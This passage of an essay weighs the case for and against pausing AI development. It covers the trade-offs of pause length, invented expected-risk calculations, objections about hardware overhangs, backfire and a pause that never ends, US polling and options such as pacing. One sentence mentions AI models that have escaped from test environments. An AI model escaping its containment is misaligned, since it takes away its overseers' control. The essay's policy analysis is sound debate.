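His figures also bear on how long a pause should last. He puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Suppose that the 50% danger without AI is spread evenly over the century, that it is as bad as an AI catastrophe, and that safe AI would end it. A one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI to below 19.4%. A ten-year pause has to lower it to below 14.3%, and a thirty-year pause to below 1.5%. No pause longer than 32 years could be worthwhile, even if it made AI perfectly safe.

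These assumptions make short pauses look worse than they are, because Alexander expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical. He concludes that short, well-designed pauses could help a lot. Someone who thinks civilisation is in less trouble could accept a much longer pause.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and an effective halt would cut this to 10%. If a campaign raises the chance of such a halt by five percentage points, it lowers the expected risk by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points.

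The campaign also adds ten points to the chance of a partial halt, which some important countries or companies ignore. If a partial halt raises the risk by three points, this adds 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points of risk, and the campaign still lowers the risk by 0.2 points overall. If a partial halt raises the risk by six points instead, this adds 0.6 points, and the campaign raises the risk overall.

| Case | Added chance of an effective halt | Added chance of a partial halt | Risk added by a partial halt | Net effect on risk |
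|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 points | 10 points | 3 points | Falls by 0.2 |
| More harmful partial halt | 5 points | 10 points | 6 points | Rises by 0.1 |
| Less persuasive campaign | 2 points | 10 points | 3 points | Rises by 0.1 |
| Campaign for a treaty that binds nobody until the major powers sign | 5 points | 4 points | 6 points | Falls by 0.26 |

There is no minimum probability of success that makes a halt worth pursuing, because the calculation depends only on how much a campaign changes the chance of each outcome. A campaign that raised the chance of an effective halt from 1% to 6% would probably still fail, but it would do as much good as one that raised it from 50% to 55%. In the original example, the campaign is worthwhile if it adds more than three percentage points to the chance of an effective halt for every ten it adds to the chance of a partial one. If a partial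 halt is twice as harmful as the example assumes, the campaign has to add more than six.

The last row shows that campaigners can improve the result by changing what they ask for. A treaty that takes effect only when the major powers have signed is less likely to end as a partial halt. The calculation leaves out other losses, including the lives that earlier AI might have saved.

### Whether a pause would backfire

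The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would probably increase the danger, partly because safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought much of the work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends, and that a pause would leave researchers with nothing better than GPT-4. Alexander replied that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, though he wanted a proper survey.

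A halt today would do less damage of this kind, because researchers could study much stronger models, including some that have escaped from test environments. They still could not study failures that appear only in more capable systems. This objection is stronger for a longer halt, since researchers would learn less and less from the models they already had.

Belrose also expects AI to jump ahead when a pause ends. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could then quickly train much more powerful systems without learning from the steps in between. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as she assumes, it grows 16-fold during a ten-year pause but only about 15% during a six-month one. Companies would probably also buy more chips during a pause, which would make the jump larger.

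*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes halting hardware as well. Its author thinks governments could verify a moratorium on hardware but not limits on software or compute. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also argued for including hardware, because China is behind in chipmaking and could use a pause to catch up. Another reader replied that the United States could keep improving its chips in the meantime. That might preserve its lead but would also make the eventual jump larger.

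Belrose's third worry is that a pause would push dangerous work underground or abroad. She predicts that illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries that had not paused, and that the least careful researchers would work for companies there. Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, similarly objects that the pause proposed in Congress would harm American AI and benefit China.

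In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), Alexander answered such objections by pointing out that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. PauseAI, the largest activist group on the subject, asks mainly for a treaty that China would also have to sign. David Krueger, the main speaker at a recent protest, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else. But Belrose is concerned with what politicians would enact, which could fall well short of what campaigners ask for.

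Even if both powers signed a treaty, the halt might be only partial. Some of Alexander's readers suggested that each government might want to cheat more than it wanted to catch the other cheating, so they would agree on weak inspections. Secret programmes would then continue, while safety researchers outside them had only old public models to study. One reader thought this would still slow AI down, because the hope of enormous profits drives much of the race. Placing inspectors inside known companies would help less in this case, since a secret programme could be elsewhere.

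### A pause that never ends

Barnett worries most that a temporary pause could become permanent. Governments made their moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests permanent, and strict regulation nearly stopped the construction of American nuclear plants for decades. He thinks an AI pause could also become permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump in AI capabilities when it ended, which would give officials another reason to extend it. He expects an indefinite pause either to collapse and cause that jump or to require ever harsher international pressure.

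In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end, that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that a long halt is infeasible. A critic can fear both that a pause would collapse and that it would never end, but the probabilities of the two can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 90% sure that a pause would collapse can give at most a 10% chance that it never ends.

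Grace thinks any delay is "probably finite by default". She offers no real rebuttal to the opposite view because she finds it so strange that she suspects she is missing the reasoning behind it.

Alexander suggests agreeing in advance on "red lines" that would start a pause and "green lines" that would end it. The green lines would specify which methods of controlling AI the two governments needed to see before they allowed development to continue. Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Dean Ball asked advocates what measure would have to be satisfied and who would decide that it had been. Green lines would provide the measure only if both governments can agree on a test, and they don't settle who would decide whether it had been met.

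### Whether campaigners defeat themselves

Landau-Taylor objects mainly to the campaign rather than the treaty. He expects that if activists convince the US government that AI is supremely powerful, the government will develop it for the military instead of halting it. He cites the activists' record with technology companies, writing that warnings about superintelligence helped inspire OpenAI and that DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by the organisation that became MIRI.

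This is a serious objection, and the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 gives it some support. But others were also telling Washington that AI was important. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an earlier national commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission warned about China's progress and called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. If officials would have heard this from the industry anyway, the activists' warnings changed less than Landau-Taylor suggests.

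His objection can be added to the illustrative calculation. Suppose the original campaign also raised the chance of a military programme by four percentage points, and that such a programme would raise the risk by five points. The extra harm would be 0.2 points, which would cancel the campaign's whole benefit. A campaign could easily do worse than that if it mainly convinced officials that whoever builds superintelligence will rule the world.

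Landau-Taylor also sees little use in buying time, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse. If he is right, later governments may handle AI less well. But a delay would also give safety researchers more time, and what they learn can accumulate even while governments deteriorate. Grace adds that regulators don't have to understand a technology to slow it down, since ignorant ones often do so by accident. This suggests that regulators could slow AI, but not that they would choose sensible conditions for restarting it.

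### Whether saying "impossible" helps to make it so

When two governments would each halt only if they expected the other to, a forecast can be partly self-fulfilling. In the earlier game comparing the two dilemmas, which used invented numbers, a state that considers catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 65% likely to pause. If its officials lower their estimate from 70% to 60% because everyone says a halt is impossible, the state races. The rival sees this and has less reason to pause.

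This happens only in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, more hopeful talk would not change either state's choice. Optimism can also do harm if it persuades one state to halt when the other does not intend to. The remedy is to find out what the other side would accept instead of assuming that it will or won't halt. As Grace points out, if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

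Forecasts about domestic politics can also discourage people from acting, and polls give some evidence about whether those forecasts are right. In September 2023, 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Three years later, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

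Other questions get more cautious answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports another poll, in which a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI.

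The results are consistent if many people want a pause with safety conditions but not an end to AI, and have not decided what to do if China refuses. The rise from 63% to 68% is not good evidence of a trend, because the questions and pollsters differed. Support might fall once a pause began to affect jobs, investments or new products.

The positions of political elites have changed more clearly since 2023. Alexander reported that the organisers of that year's debate could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause that thousands of people had called for. By the end of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies had called for pacing, members of Congress had proposed a pause, and the US and Chinese governments had announced talks on AI risks. None of this makes a treaty likely, and all of these polls were of Americans, whose votes do not decide China's policy. But it is now harder to argue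 that a slowdown is politically unthinkable in the United States.

### Options that need less agreement

Campaigners can ask for something easier to achieve than a joint halt. The table compares the main options.

| Option | Who has to agree | What happens if rivals refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Joint halt | The United States and China first, then most other countries | It doesn't start, or becomes a partial halt |
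| Pacing | A few companies or one government, for a modest slowdown | The leader loses some of its lead |
| Short pause by the leader just before dangerous AI | One company or country | The leader has to restart before rivals catch up |
| Preparing for a later joint pause | Officials willing to negotiate and test inspections | Development continues as before |

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander calls a short pause just before dangerous AI a "surgical" pause. If the leader is two years ahead, it can stop for slightly less than two years and use the time for safety research on its most advanced models. But the leader may not know how far ahead it is or how close its systems are to being dangerous, and an American lead of about seven months would leave little time for a pause.

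Pacing requires less of rivals, but it also gains less time. The joint pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is temporary. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. He wants to avoid the risks so that people can enjoy the benefits. Someone who rejects a permanent ban because it would sacrifice those benefits could still accept his plan.

Preparing for a later pause requires the least agreement. Governments could test inspections, choose the red and green lines, and keep a draft treaty ready in case an accident changes minds. One of Alexander's readers thought this would be worth doing even if the chance of success were low.

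For example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a frightening but survivable accident, and preparation raises the chance of an effective halt afterward from 10% to 30%. Preparation would add six percentage points to the overall chance of a halt, slightly more than the campaign in the first example. If a halt still cut the risk of catastrophe by ten points, preparation would lower that risk by 0.6 points on average.

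A halt that began after an accident might achieve less than one that began now, because some of the danger would already have passed or become harder to control. The first clear warning might also be a disaster from which nobody could recover. And China may become less willing to agree to a halt. Another of Alexander's readers argued that China has more reason to accept a pause now, while it is behind in chips, than it will have in two years.
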